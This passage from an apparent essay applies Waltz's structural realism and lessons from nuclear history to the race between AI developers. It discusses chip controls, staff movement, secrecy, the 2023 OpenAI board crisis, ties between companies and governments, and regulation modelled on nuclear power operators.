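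Shared suppliers also give governments a way to control the industry. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works that look for lessons in nuclear history, describes proposals to control advanced chips the way states control uranium. A few companies make these chips, and inspectors can count them more easily than they can inspect software. The comparison has limits because chips aren't radioactive, so they are harder to detect, and because a model can spread as a file once it has been trained.

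Staff and ideas also move freely between developers. Financial Express lists Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, among the Anthropic staff who lost access to Fable 5 under the June order. California, where both companies are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. States can lose scientists and secrets too, but they seldom let their weapons designers work for a rival.

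In the basic race model, the movement of staff between developers makes a tie more likely and therefore increases the danger. If departing staff helped the runner-up halve a gap of 0.2, a leader facing full enmity would have to cut its safety level from 0.2 to 0.1. But people who change jobs or talk to former colleagues can also make progress harder to hide. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, this makes pacing easier to sustain.

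Secrecy may not preserve a lead even if no one changes jobs. Soviet spies got through the strict security of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. The review cites Toby Ord, who argues from this that an AI project with equally strict security would still leak its main ideas, and its rivals would stay close behind. A developer that put off its safety work until just before a breakthrough would then have very little time for it.

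### Who decides inside a developer

Waltz treats each state as a single actor. *What is Wrong with Mearsheimer's Offensive Realism*, a critique of a later theory in the same school, counts this assumption among the school's flaws. The assumption also describes some AI developers poorly. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Within five days, OpenAI agreed to take him back.

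OpenAI's position among its rivals hardly changed that week, so the theory can't explain who won. But the episode shows how competition from outside can affect a company through its staff and investors. A board that wants to slow down has to keep people who could work elsewhere. Customers can leave even more easily, while most citizens can't quickly leave their state for another. These pressures could make developers more alike than their founders' opinions would suggest, if staff and customers mostly want the same things.

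### Companies with some of a state's power

One reply to these objections is that governments control developers in law but not in practice. Singh and Reuel describe several ways a company can weaken its government's control. It can lobby, build new systems faster than officials can write rules, or keep its technical details secret, as OpenAI did with GPT-4. It can also move to a country with looser rules, or threaten to. This threat matters most where the economy depends on such companies. In Singapore, for example, technology contributed 17.7% of national output in 2024.

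Moving abroad doesn't always free a company from its old government. Manus, which builds AI agents on other developers' models, moved from China to Singapore in 2025. When Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry still decided to examine the deal. A frontier developer would find moving harder, because it needs enormous data centres as well as people.

Companies have sometimes held the powers of a state. Singh and Reuel note that the British East India Company had its own army and collected taxes. No AI developer has an army or collects taxes, and even very large technology companies can lose a conflict with a government. Russia banned Facebook and Instagram in 2022, for instance, although their owner, Meta, had billions of users worldwide.

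Singh and Reuel mainly argue that companies and states often strengthen each other. DeepSeek censors its answers to comply with Chinese rules, and Chinese public services use its models. In the United States, the Trump administration has removed regulations and backed a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The paper gives one detailed case for each of its four kinds of relationship and has no measure of power, so it can't show which kind is most common. But if a company and its government worked together closely enough, a theory of states might describe the pair better than a theory of firms would describe the company.

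### A danger that falls on everyone

AI developers share the risk of a catastrophe, as nuclear rivals do, but theirs could come from an accident rather than a deliberate attack. A state can deter a nuclear attack by threatening to retaliate, because its rival can choose not to attack. The same threat wouldn't prevent an AI accident, which the developer doesn't intend and which would harm the developer too. A developer needs a reason to take more care with its own systems, and a rival that responds by building more powerful AI increases the danger.

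*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* covers researchers who see other important differences. Private companies lead AI development, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology early on. AI is also software, progresses quickly and is hard to inspect. Hiroshima made the effects of an atomic bomb clear, but there is no comparable agreement about the dangers of AI.

The review concludes that nuclear history is still useful, mainly for purposes that don't require the two technologies to be alike. It supplies concepts for thinking about strategy, examples of what to avoid, and precedents for ambitious proposals that might otherwise seem absurd. The Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal to put atomic energy under international control, is one warning. According to one of the works reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. AI developers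 who are behind could raise the same objection to a common limit on speed that froze the current ranking.

This favourable verdict partly results from how the review chose its sources. It included only works that used nuclear history to make recommendations for AI, so most of the writers already thought the comparison worth making. Most of the review's strategic lessons also concern states.

Developers are more like the operators of nuclear power stations than like nuclear-armed states. Those operators need permission to run a dangerous technology, and the works on domestic regulation suggest similar rules for AI. A developer would have to show in advance that its risks were below a set limit, report accidents and near misses, and carry insurance against large losses.

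Power companies also share the consequences of one another's mistakes. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect each other's plants, because another serious accident could have turned the public against all of them. AI developers also share a reputation and have begun to let in outside evaluators. But most of the power companies had local monopolies, so they didn't lose customers to each other by being careful. A federal regulator could also shut their plants if they ignored the inspectors.

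### When a structural theory would still be informative

Waltz thought his theory could explain a state's behaviour only when outside pressures outweighed its internal disposition, which he said seldom happens. Explaining why states in similar positions act differently requires a theory of what goes on inside them. The same limit applies to developers. A structural theory might explain why several companies with different founders all tied their safety promises to what rivals do, but not why OpenAI shelved a particular model in September 2026.

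Waltz's theory should be most informative about conduct that no government controls, and about companies that couldn't sell themselves or move to a smaller market if they fell behind. In late 2026, governments have less control over how fast companies train models in the United States than over who can use the finished models. Anthropic and OpenAI fit the second condition better than Google does because they depend on income from AI. If competitive position determines how developers behave, Google should find it easier than the other two to delay a model when the race is close. If Google hurries just as much, the explanation probably lies in its managers, its investors or something else the theory leaves out.
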